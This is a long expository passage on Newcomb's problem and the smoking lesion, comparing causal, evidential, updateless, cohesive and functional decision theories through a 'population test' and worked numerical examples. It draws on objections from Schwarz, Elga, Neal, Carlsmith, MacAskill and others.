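Burgess later compared this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she gets the money for intending to drink it, whether or not she does. She has an excellent reason to form the intention, but none to carry it out. Burgess concludes that people can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. The puzzle also suggests that someone may be unable to form such an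 intention if she can see that she will have no reason to act on it.

An agent can get around the difficulty by making a commitment that leaves her nothing to decide later. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says that such an agent turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. If she knows about the problem before the prediction, binding herself to one-box is clearly a good idea, and she will then take one box. But in his view she doesn't *decide* to take it, and nobody could rationally decide to. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that theories such as FDT aren't really rivals of CDT and EDT, and that we should call their subject "commitment theory".

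Many one-boxers may think this way. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to fill it, and many agreed that they would also leave the $1,000 if both boxes were transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case, because the agent can already see what is in them.

Schwarz also doubts that everyone should bind themselves to one-boxing in case they meet a predictor. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone sensible takes both boxes in the demon's game, but those with a policy of one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000. If the two games are equally likely and both predictors are perfect, the one-boxing policy yields $500,500 on average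 and the two-boxing policy yields $501,000.

A commenter replied that such demons are rare, while everyday life often rewards people whom others can trust to pass up some money. Schwarz answered that this may oversimplify what people want, since they also care about things like integrity and reputation. Neither had figures for how often people face each kind of problem. The question doesn't arise in the population test, which assumes that everyone faces the original problem once.

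### A good policy and an irrational act

Burgess's position is one version of a general reply from causal theorists, that a good policy can require an irrational act. Yudkowsky himself gives an example where this is clearly right. A superintelligence offers a man two boxes and threatens to kill his daughter unless he picks the one that comes first in alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. If he could rewrite his mind to choose that way, he should, but this doesn't show that alphabetical order is a rational basis for choosing.

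Elga (2019) tests the reply against a harder case in *Newcomb University*, a short philosophical play. Professor Causey, a causal theorist, works in a building where the electrical outlets scan the brains of people who approach them.

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the outlet | Shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leave it alone | Worse shock | Nothing |

Causey is better off touching an outlet whatever it has predicted, so he touches every one he passes. The predictions are so accurate that he gets a shock each time and has never heard the melody, while visitors walk past the outlets unharmed.

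In a note to the play, Elga lists what a causal theorist might say about this. Causey would do well to become someone who leaves the outlets alone, or to find another job, and it may be irrational of him not to. CDT can agree with this criticism of how he manages his life. But once an outlet has predicted his touch, the milder shock is the best he can get.

One-boxers answer that Newcomb's predictor cares only about which decision people will make, while the superintelligence with the alphabet cares how they make it. Someone who weighs consequences can't satisfy the superintelligence even by picking the right box. But a rational agent can get Newcomb's million if she predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, the problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". The claim that the predictor rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing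 is irrational, which is what the two sides disagree about.

This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the one-boxers' wealth as a reward for irrationality. But it doesn't refute Burgess, whose case for two-boxing rests on what the agent can still affect in the second stage. He can agree that the predictor responds only to her expected decision, and add that the predictor has already responded by the time she reaches that stage.

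### The agent's own evidence

An evidential theorist can recommend one box without mentioning policies at all. From her point of view, the trouble with the population test is that it uses the wrong probabilities. EDT's formula should take account of everything else the agent knows, *B*, as well as her act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a & B) × u(a, s)

Other people's results matter only as far as they affect these probabilities. If an agent in our mixed population knows nothing that sets her apart from the others, abstaining is good evidence that she lacks the lesion. Learning what would happen if everyone abstained doesn't change that, so she has no reason to revise her choice.

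EDT and the population test can also give different answers when there is a predictor. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show with an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra has asked one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. The student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can infer that her opaque box is almost certainly empty. She learns nothing more from her own choice, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

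The population test favors taking one box, because Cassandra would have filled the students' boxes if they had all been known for one-boxing. The evidential theorist regards this as a fact about other possible students. The student actually choosing has good evidence that her box is empty, and leaving the $1,000 behind would give her no reason to think otherwise.

Relying on one's own evidence has a drawback, which Elga's play illustrates with a second professor. Evidentia wants to minimize the number of shocks that her visitor, Neutra, receives. A week ago, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it made sure that Neutra got twenty shocks that week. Evidentia therefore takes out a stun gun, because shocking Neutra now would be excellent evidence that Neutra escaped the twenty. When Neutra, who remembers last week, tries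 to tell her what happened, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. Whatever she heard, she would conclude that another shock was pointless, and the device would have predicted that she wouldn't give it.

Neutra thinks both professors are mad. They ask her which decision rule implies this, since almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both are mad. Her combination of views resembles that of someone who wants to one-box and smoke, so we might expect the population test to imply her verdict.

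If, before being scanned, everyone had a policy of leaving the outlets alone, nobody would get a shock, so the test counts against Causey. But if, before the device made its predictions, everyone had a policy of never shocking visitors, every visitor would get twenty shocks instead of one. The test therefore supports Evidentia. The one-person version does too, because a causal theorist who cared about Neutra would have bound herself in advance to deliver the single shock.

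Elga thinks that the two professors face the same choice apart from "window dressing", and that this dressing misleads our intuitions in at least one of the cases. The population test also treats the two cases alike, because both involve a predictor. Its results match common intuitions about the boxes and the lesion, but Neutra's reaction suggests that those intuitions may come from something other than what the test checks.

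## Theories that choose policies instead of acts

A causal theorist can agree that one-boxing is the better policy and still take both boxes, because she thinks the best policy doesn't settle which act is rational. According to several other decision theories, a rational agent works out which policy is best and does what it prescribes, even if she never committed herself to it. These theories generally give the same answer as the population test in Newcomb's problem. Whether they also do so in the smoking lesion depends on how they connect a person's policy with the lesion.

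### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed what people later called updateless decision theory (UDT). It appeared on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. UDT's central idea is to choose by one's prior beliefs, before taking later observations into account.

Dai had AI systems in mind and described the chooser as an algorithm, S. It takes an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. We can think of the world as a large program that runs S in one or more places. If S returns Y on input X, it does so everywhere the world runs S on X. A different algorithm that always gives the same output as S will also return Y on X, and a predictor's model of the chooser could be such an algorithm.

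In the original version, S returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is how good that history is, and P_Y(E) is how likely that history is if S returns Y on the input it has received. S doesn't first rule out histories that conflict with what it has observed.

This version chooses an output for each input separately, which can go wrong. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which we toss a coin, show it to the agent and let her choose between $10 and $20. We also simulate what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay her nothing if the two choices differ. An agent who expects to choose $10 after tails may then choose $10 after heads. Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose her responses to all possible inputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless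 Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a map that assigns an output to every possible input, and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent's algorithm implements f. The agent finds the map with the highest EU and gives the output that map assigns to her actual input. In the coin example, the best map has her choose $20 either way.

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes the same thing whatever the opaque box contains, so she has only two maps to compare. If she thinks the prediction is 99% likely to match her map, each map is worth the same as the corresponding policy in the population test. But M represents one agent's beliefs, whereas the test uses the share of people in each hidden state.

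UDT also covers people who have already seen how things turned out. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid after heads. Suppose Omega is always right and 10,000 people face this problem. If they all have a policy of paying, about half lose $100 and half gain $10,000, for an average gain of about $4,950. If they all have a policy of refusing, nobody gains or loses anything. The population test therefore favors the policy of paying, but a causal theorist can accept this and still refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads. Under UDT, the agent should pay even then, although she knows she will get nothing in return.

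An updateless agent can still use evidence. Dai shows this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. An agent draws the balls one at a time and scores points for accurate forecasts of the next color. Her best policy is to assign red a probability equal to the share of red balls remaining, so after drawing one red ball she should say 4/9, as she would if she updated her beliefs in the usual way. UDT's recommendations differ from those of ordinary updating only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in histories where she observes something else.

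### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reached a similar theory by a different route. He was replying to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had argued that it shouldn't count against a decision theory if following it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. In one of their examples, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. She will lose her place in Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and loses her place. She could have kept it if she had been able to bind herself to stop after a hundred. Meacham thinks her loss still counts against the theory she followed, because she can't bind herself and would have done better by following other theories.

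Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. A comprehensive strategy, *c*, assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, and its score is

CoEU(c) = Σ ic(w : c) × iu(w)

Here *w* is a possible world, iu(w) is its value according to the agent's initial preferences, and ic(w : c) is its probability, according to her initial beliefs, on the supposition that she follows strategy *c*. Meacham suggests that her initial beliefs should be the ones she ought to have without any evidence. He leaves open what kind of supposition the colon represents. We get an evidential version of the theory if it represents conditional probability, and a causal version if it represents what following the strategy would cause.

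Cohesive decision theory has some odd results. In one of Meacham's examples, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. The population test has the same weakness, because it assumes that everyone follows the policy, even if some people would adopt it and then lapse.

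Meacham also sketches a global version, which assigns a strategy to every possible agent. It resembles the population test, except that it can assign different strategies to different people. The earlier predictor fills every box if it expects most people to one-box. If an agent scores global strategies by her own payoff, the best one has everyone else one-boxing while she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The population test instead favors one-boxing for everyone.

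### Functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed or accurately modelled. Yudkowsky and Soares base the theory on what they call subjunctive dependence. The behavior of two systems subjunctively depends on a function if both compute it.

The two distant calculators described earlier are related in this way because their answers depend on the same function. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

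CDT and FDT both use interventions, but on different variables:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximizes E(payoff | do(act = *a*))

FDT: choose the *a* that maximizes E(payoff | do(output of my decision procedure = *a*))

The "do" means that the agent sets the variable in her model of the world and changes only what depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent called Fiona who follows FDT exactly. In Newcomb's problem she reasons like this:

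1. Her act depends on the output of her decision procedure. So does the prediction, because the predictor has an accurate model of that procedure.
2. If the output is "one box", she takes one box and it is full with probability 0.99. This is worth $990,000.
3. If the output is "both boxes", she takes both and the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. This is worth $11,000.
4. So she takes one box.

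By the end, Fiona is almost certain that the opaque box is full, but she still leaves the other $1,000. To consider taking it, she has to suppose that her procedure gives a different output, and then the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her choice changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same, though she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

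The smoking lesion takes longer to model because the lesion affects what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and that everyone else mildly dislikes it. The lesion therefore determines which of two versions of the procedure controls Fiona's act, one with a taste for smoking or one without. Fiona doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

Suppose she is running the version with the taste for smoking but can't tell. If she has the lesion, she smokes if that version outputs "smoke" and doesn't if it outputs "abstain". In her model, neither output changes the probability of the lesion, *p*, or her risk of cancer. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000, which is $200 if 20% of people have the lesion. In the simpler problem where everyone enjoys smoking, it is better by $1,000.

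Fiona's conclusions follow from the arrows in her model. An arrow runs from her decision procedure to the prediction, but none runs from the procedure to the lesion or the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the arrows this way because only the predictor reasons about the agent. They admit that nobody has a general method for inferring these dependencies from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

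### Who shares the procedure

FDT replaces "everyone" in the population test with the places where an agent's procedure is computed or modelled. Suppose Fiona lives in a town where the other 9,999 people are committed two-boxers. If the predictor models each person separately, none of her figures change, so she should still one-box, and she doesn't need to imagine the whole town changing its mind to reach that conclusion.

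If the predictor follows the majority, she does need to know how many people share her procedure. If nobody else does, her output makes no difference to what most people do, so she should take both boxes for the extra $1,000. But if 6,000 people share it and the other 4,000 always two-box, she should one-box, because an output of "one box" creates a majority of one-boxers and gets her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The population test favors one-boxing in both cases, so it is a poor guide for someone when the people around her don't share her procedure.

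The same idea applies when there is no predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent, Fiona, and her psychological twin. Fiona cooperates because the same reasoning will lead her twin to cooperate. She would defect against a stranger whose choice came from a different procedure.

This answers the complaint that a chooser has no reason to care what would happen if unrelated people changed their policies. It also raises the question of how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. Two calculators can differ in design and still compute the same sum, but it is harder to say when two people are computing the same decision, especially if they weigh similar considerations slightly differently. A predictor that relies on cues may not model the procedure at all.

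### Policies as evidence

Choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to justify both one-boxing and smoking. Suppose an agent scores policies by conditional probability:

V(π) = Σ P(s | π) × u(π, s)

Take the earlier population in which 20% of people have the lesion. Suppose now that the lesion affects the policies people adopt, so that 90% of those who have it adopt a policy of smoking, compared with 10% of everyone else. An agent who knows this, and considers herself typical, starts with these probabilities:

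P(lesion | policy of smoking) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

P(lesion | policy of abstaining) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

If everyone enjoys smoking, the policy of abstaining therefore scores about $651,000 higher, just as the act of abstaining did for an ordinary evidential agent. The agent has used only her prior beliefs, which already include the correlation, so it makes no difference whether she updates on later observations.

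Choosing policies corrects some of EDT's mistakes. In XOR blackmail, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor who knows whether she has termites sends her a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. Under EDT, she should pay once the letter arrives, because paying would mean that she has no termites.

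Suppose 100 houses out of 10,000 have termites. If every owner's policy is to pay, the predictor writes to the 9,900 without termites, and they pay a total of $9.9 million. If every owner's policy is to refuse, it writes to the 100 with termites and collects nothing. The same 100 houses have termites in either case. So an evidential agent who chooses a policy using her prior beliefs will refuse, as long as she doesn't think termites are more common among people who refuse. Her mistake under ordinary EDT came from choosing after the letter had arrived, and using her prior beliefs removes it. This doesn't help in the smoking lesion if those beliefs link the lesion to the policy itself.

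Choosing a policy instead of an act can even make things worse. Suppose that only people with the lesion crave cigarettes and enjoy smoking. An agent who notices the craving then knows that she has the lesion, so under ordinary EDT she should smoke, as in the tickle defence. But suppose she chooses a policy by her prior beliefs, and 90% of people with the lesion have the policy "smoke if you feel the craving", compared with 10% of people without the lesion. The policy "never smoke" still scores about $651,000 higher. She should therefore give up smoking because, by her prior beliefs, that policy is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, even though she already knows that she does.

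If the lesion instead affects only the craving, and not which map people adopt, the chance of the lesion is 20% under both maps. "Smoke if you feel the craving" is then worth $794,200 and "never smoke" $794,000, a difference of $200, as in Fiona's calculation. An evidential agent who chooses policies can therefore smoke, but only if her prior already treats the lesion as independent of her policy.

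The table compares the ways of scoring a policy when everyone enjoys smoking. In the evidential row, the lesion influences people's policies, as in the example above.

| How the agent scores a policy | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| By what it is evidence for | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Abstaining, by about $651,000 |
| By what it causes, if the predictor examines her policy | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
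| By what it causes, if the prediction was made before she was born | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
| By what subjunctively depends on her procedure | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |

The table includes both the evidential and causal versions of Meacham's theory. Under the causal version, an agent two-boxes if the prediction was made before her birth, because no commitment she could have made would have influenced it.

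It is less clear where UDT belongs. According to LessWrong, UDT treats consequences as EDT does, and Dai doesn't endorse the causal-style graphs used in FDT. Whether a follower of UDT smokes therefore depends on what M implies about the lesion. One defence is that an agent who knows her own code gets no further evidence about the lesion from its output, but still learns something about the prediction, because the predictor worked out that output too. Unlike the tickle defence, this would justify one-boxing as well as smoking. But it requires her to know how the lesion would show up in her code. If she knows only that people whose code outputs "smoke" usually have the lesion, learning that her own code outputs "smoke" is still evidence that she has it.

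### Carlsmith and the choice of a starting point

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a case where causal reasoning seems plainly wrong to him to argue for choosing policies. An AI system and an exact copy sit in separate rooms and receive identical inputs. Each can send the other $1 million or keep $1,000. Both programs are deterministic, so whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Carlsmith calls this a kind of control without causation.

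Suppose the system is 99% sure that its copy will keep the money. Under CDT, keeping is worth $11,000 and sending $10,000. But if the system sends the money, its copy will too, so the system should expect $1 million. Carlsmith objects that CDT compares the options using amounts the agent shouldn't expect to receive.

EDT gives the right figures in this case, but Carlsmith doesn't think it is adequate as it stands. He suspects that an attractive version would tell us to follow the policy we would have wanted to commit to from a position where we "forget" some of what we now know. This can mean knowingly accepting a lower payoff, as when someone hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging after seeing heads. Carlsmith doesn't consider this a decisive objection, but he finds it very unclear which position we should go back to and what policy we would choose there.

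In counterfactual mugging, the moment before the coin toss is a natural point from which to choose a policy, because the agent would have wanted to commit herself then. The smoking lesion has no comparable moment. To reach a position that favors smoking, an evidential agent might have to forget that smokers tend to have the lesion. But if she may ignore that correlation because it is misleading, she needs a reason to keep relying on the predictor's record in Newcomb's problem. Forgetting doesn't provide that reason, so Carlsmith's proposal can't by itself distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion.

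### Schwarz's objections to FDT

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) grew out of his philosophy journal review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. His main objection is that FDT gives terrible advice to people already in trouble. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin a man unless he pays $1, and the man will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. A follower of FDT might refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but this man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

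Whether Fiona pays depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. In a version from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of paying then costs $1,000 per person and a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so Fiona refuses. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. One commenter argued from this that Schwarz had misapplied FDT to the $1 demand. Schwarz replied that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer still produces the result he objects to. With a demand of $1 and a loss of $1,000,000, the error rate must be below one in a million.

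His objection applies equally to someone who uses the population test to decide what to do. When 10,000 people face the $1,000 demand, they lose $10 million in total if everyone pays and $9 million if everyone refuses, so refusing is the better policy. But when everyone refuses, nine people lose $1,000,000 each, and any of them could have prevented their loss by paying $1,000.

Another commenter replied that, if the predictions are perfect, nobody who follows FDT will ever receive such a threat. Schwarz answered that his examples all involve fallible predictors. A further reply was that the man can't be sure he is real, since he might be a hypothetical version of himself that the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz finds this unclear, because he is certain that he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He acknowledges that he and the defenders of FDT can't settle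 their disagreement from neutral premises.

A different objection concerns other people who use the same decision procedure. In Schwarz's example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even if miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. Someone who followed CDT would remain childless and have a better life.

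Commenters objected that the father's situation can't have been quite the same, because he too would have needed a reason to accept a miserable life. If that reason was his own existence, we can ask the same question about the grandfather, and so on. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. The population test can't help here, because the policy affects how many people there are to count.

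Schwarz also thinks FDT lacks a definite method for imagining that a procedure gives a different output. If Fiona's procedure outputs "one box", that is a mathematical fact, and she has to suppose it is false to consider two-boxing. Anything follows from a false mathematical statement, including both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from unproved conjectures, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them.

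Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". It isn't mathematically impossible, since there are agents of both kinds. It is close to the population test, which compares people with different policies. But we would still have to decide whether to suppose that an agent of the smoking kind is also more likely to have the lesion. FDT assumes an answer to that question in its graph.

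### Whether the test supports these theories

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by pointing to how well its followers do. In the population test, people who one-box and smoke do better on average than people with any other combination of policies. How much this result adds to their case depends on how we should measure success.

In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better, on average across a population, than selfish followers of CDT, but he denies that this is an adequate test. He would rather compare how well people do in the situations they actually face, however those situations came about. By that measure two-boxers do better, whatever is in the box. One-boxers do better only when we count a policy's effect on what is in the box, which the population test is designed to do.

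Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem itself. This excludes a predictor that punishes people simply for following FDT. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. He sees no neutral definition of fairness under which FDT always does best.

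The test and FDT also share the assumption that the predictions would change with people's policies and the lesions would not. We assumed this when we calculated W, and Fiona assumes it when she draws an arrow from her procedure to the prediction and none to the lesion. The agreement between the test and FDT is therefore not independent confirmation, since anyone who rejected the assumption would reject both results.

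The assumption is easier to check for the population test than for FDT, because we could run the trial described earlier and teach one-boxing in randomly chosen towns. If those towns got more full boxes, that would also support the causal version of Meacham's theory. But FDT extends to cases without such causal influence, such as two distant calculators that nobody built to a common design. Such a trial can't show that an agent in those cases should treat her choice as settling what happens elsewhere.

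Policy-selection theories start from the assumption that the rational act is the one that follows from the best policy. The population test doesn't establish this, even where the trial applies.

A case from the comments on Schwarz's post gives some reason to accept the link without appealing to a predictor. A commenter described a plane controlled by three autopilots, and Schwarz replaced them with three human pilots who see the same data and vote on whether to continue or divert. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of the pilots, in which case it would be best to divert. A single vote matters only if the other two pilots disagree, and their disagreement would suggest that something is wrong. It therefore seems that a pilot who follows CDT should vote to divert. If all three do, they divert a plane that almost certainly has nothing wrong with it.

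Schwarz shared the intuition that the pilots should vote to continue, and he called CDT's apparent advice "at first glance, perplexing". A follower of FDT would vote to continue because the other pilots are reasoning in the same way from the same data. But the three votes together determine where the plane goes, whereas a choice in Newcomb's problem doesn't affect what the predictor put in the boxes.

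## Cases in which the test gives no clear answer

To apply the population test, we need to know whether a new policy would change the hidden state. This is easy in the usual stories, because the predictor models each person, while the lesion has nothing to do with anyone's policy. The question is harder to answer when a predictor relies on facts that people can't change, or when a lesion affects how they make decisions.

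### Predicting from categories

The category predictor that Neal describes is a good example. As before, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do.

If the predictor expected each person to do what most people in her category do, as we assumed earlier, it would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants it to be equally accurate about both, which requires some randomness. The most accurate way to achieve this is to fill every box in the small category and to give each person in the large one a 13.9% chance of a full box. The predictor is then right about 77.0% of one-boxers and 77.0% of two-boxers. In a town of 10,000 people, this gives:

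| | Large category | Small category | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Two-boxers | 7,600 | 900 | 8,500 |
| Chance of a full box | 13.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| One-boxers with full boxes | 56 | 1,100 | 1,156 |
| Two-boxers with full boxes | 1,056 | 900 | 1,956 |

One-boxers average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000. Yet a person's chance of a full box depends only on her category. One-boxers do better because 73% of them are in the small category, compared with 11% of two-boxers.

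If everyone adopts the same policy, the result depends on whether the predictor collects new figures before it fills the boxes:

| | Boxes filled: all one-box / all two-box | Average payoff: all one-box / all two-box |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor keeps its old figures | 31.1% / 31.1% | $311,000 / $312,000 |
| The predictor collects new figures | 100% / 0% | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |

With old figures, the categories work just like the lesion. When everyone one-boxes, the one-boxers' advantage disappears and the town loses $1,000 per person. But if the figures are new, everyone gets rich when everyone one-boxes.

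We can't tell from the predictor's record which row to use. Nor can we hold its accuracy at 77%, as we held the standard predictor's at 99%, because its accuracy would change in either case. With old figures, it would be right about 31% of people if they all one-boxed and 69% if they all two-boxed. With new figures, it would be right about everyone.

As in the impersonal Newcomb problem, Neal's predictor gets its figures by deceiving samples of people into thinking they face the real problem. The people who later face the real boxes need not have been in any of these samples. If they become one-boxers after the sampling, the change comes too late to affect the predictions, even if it happens long before they see the boxes.

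Even a new survey of the whole town would give an individual little reason to change her policy. Suppose one more person in the large category becomes a one-boxer before the survey, and the predictor adjusts its probabilities to remain equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Everyone in that category then becomes about 0.035 percentage points more likely to have a full box. This is worth about $350 to the new one-boxer, who gives up $1,000. The other 7,999 people in the category also gain about $350 each, or $2.8 million altogether. The new policy is good for the town largely because people's policies affect one another's boxes, which doesn't happen in the standard problem.

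What the chooser knows about the categories matters for EDT but not for the population test. If she knows her own category and how often the predictor fills boxes for people in it, she is like the philosophy student facing Cassandra, who should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. Neal doesn't count this as a Newcomb problem. The situation can still be a Newcomb problem if she doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on her brain volume or a gene variant. It can also be one if she knows her category but has little idea how people in it choose. The averages in the table are the same in all these situations.

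### An imaginary program and a town of two peoples

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky once claimed to have a category predictor. Neal reports that after 40 people had answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, the psychologists told them that a program from MIT had analyzed their answers. The psychologists also claimed that 92% of earlier participants who took one box had found the prize, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box.

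The program didn't exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. But the psychologists later found a simple rule, based on people's earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate how well the rule would work on other people, since the psychologists chose it using the same 40 responses. Even an accurate rule might not respond to a change of policy. If all 40 people had arrived as committed one-boxers, its predictions would have changed only if their policy had also changed their answers about the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

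Neal argues that anyone facing a predictor of this kind should take both boxes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, food, family ties and reading. Some of these differences may affect how they choose. The predictor might have church membership lists, library records or everyone's bowling scores. Whatever it uses, it is right 80% of the time, so a woman about to take both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty.

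She could try to explain why. Perhaps reading *The Divine Comedy* inclines people to take both boxes, and the predictor knows who has borrowed it. Neal thinks that if she were sure of this explanation, she would see that taking both boxes is right, just as smoking is right for someone with the lesion. The same goes for every other explanation she could think of, so she should take both boxes without knowing which explanation is correct. He thinks the smoking lesion seems clearer only because there are just two possibilities, having the lesion or not, and both are easy to imagine.

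An evidential theorist can reject this argument, because it applies the dominance argument to one causal story after another. But the argument makes it harder to believe that the woman could benefit from leaving $1,000 behind. A predictor with library records has no special insight into what she is thinking now. This point is compatible with the second row of the table, which concerns what the town should do before the predictor collects its figures.

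### A predictor that reads one gene

Some predictors might rely on a single fact about each person. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), the philosopher John Pollock argued that the usual arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing are incomplete until we consider how the predictor works, and that doing so supports a form of CDT. According to Neal, Pollock thinks a predictor without magical powers must rely on some objective property correlated with people's choices, such as a gene.

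Suppose people with one variant of the gene usually one-box and people with the other usually two-box. A chooser who took a genetic test would know what was in the opaque box, and Pollock considers it uncontroversial that she should then take both boxes. Since she would take both whatever the result, he concludes that she should also take both without the test, and that it would be a mistake to pay $500 for the test.

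Ahmed replies that the test gives her a different problem. Before she takes it, her choice is evidence of which variant she has, and so of what is in the box. Afterwards, her choice gives her no new evidence about either. One-boxing could therefore be rational before the test and two-boxing after it. Assuming otherwise means assuming that this kind of evidence doesn't matter, which evidential theorists deny.

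Pollock also had an answer to one-boxers who point to their wealth. If both variants are equally common among rational people, and all these people take both boxes, they average $501,000. Neal objects that taking both boxes would then not indicate an empty box, so these people wouldn't be facing Newcomb's problem.

Under the population test, a predictor that always reads the same gene is like the lesion. If half the town has each variant, people get an average of $500,000 if everyone one-boxes and $501,000 if everyone two-boxes. But the predictor must have had some reason to choose that gene. If it chose the gene by comparing people's genes with their choices, it might have chosen a different one under a new policy.

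In a discussion of *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a commenter raised the possibility that the genes associated with two-boxing depend on what followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) choose. If they one-box, the associated genes will be those that override people's deliberation or incline them to decide in other ways. If they two-box, any genes that incline people to follow UDT will also be associated with two-boxing.

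Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 have a gene that makes them take both boxes, however they reason. Another 3,000 follow UDT because of a gene that only they have, and the remaining 6,000 one-box. The predictor picks one gene associated with two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty for everyone who has it.

| | Predictor always picks the compulsion gene | Predictor picks the two-boxing gene with the most carriers |
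|---|---|---|
| Followers of UDT one-box | $1,000,000 each | $1,000,000 each |
| Followers of UDT two-box | $1,001,000 each | $1,000 each |

Nobody's genes change in either column, but the followers' policy matters in the second because it affects which gene the predictor reads. The commenter pointed out that the problem doesn't specify how Omega chooses the gene, so we can't tell which column applies. Everyone in the example could two-box, but 1,000 people can't one-box, so we can compare the two policies only for people who can choose either.

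### Scots, English and gradual changes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues against FDT using a predictor that relies on nationality. He supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. The predictor may know only whether the chooser is Scottish or English. Since it isn't running her algorithm or anything like it, FDT would apparently treat the correlation as a mere statistical regularity and recommend taking both boxes.

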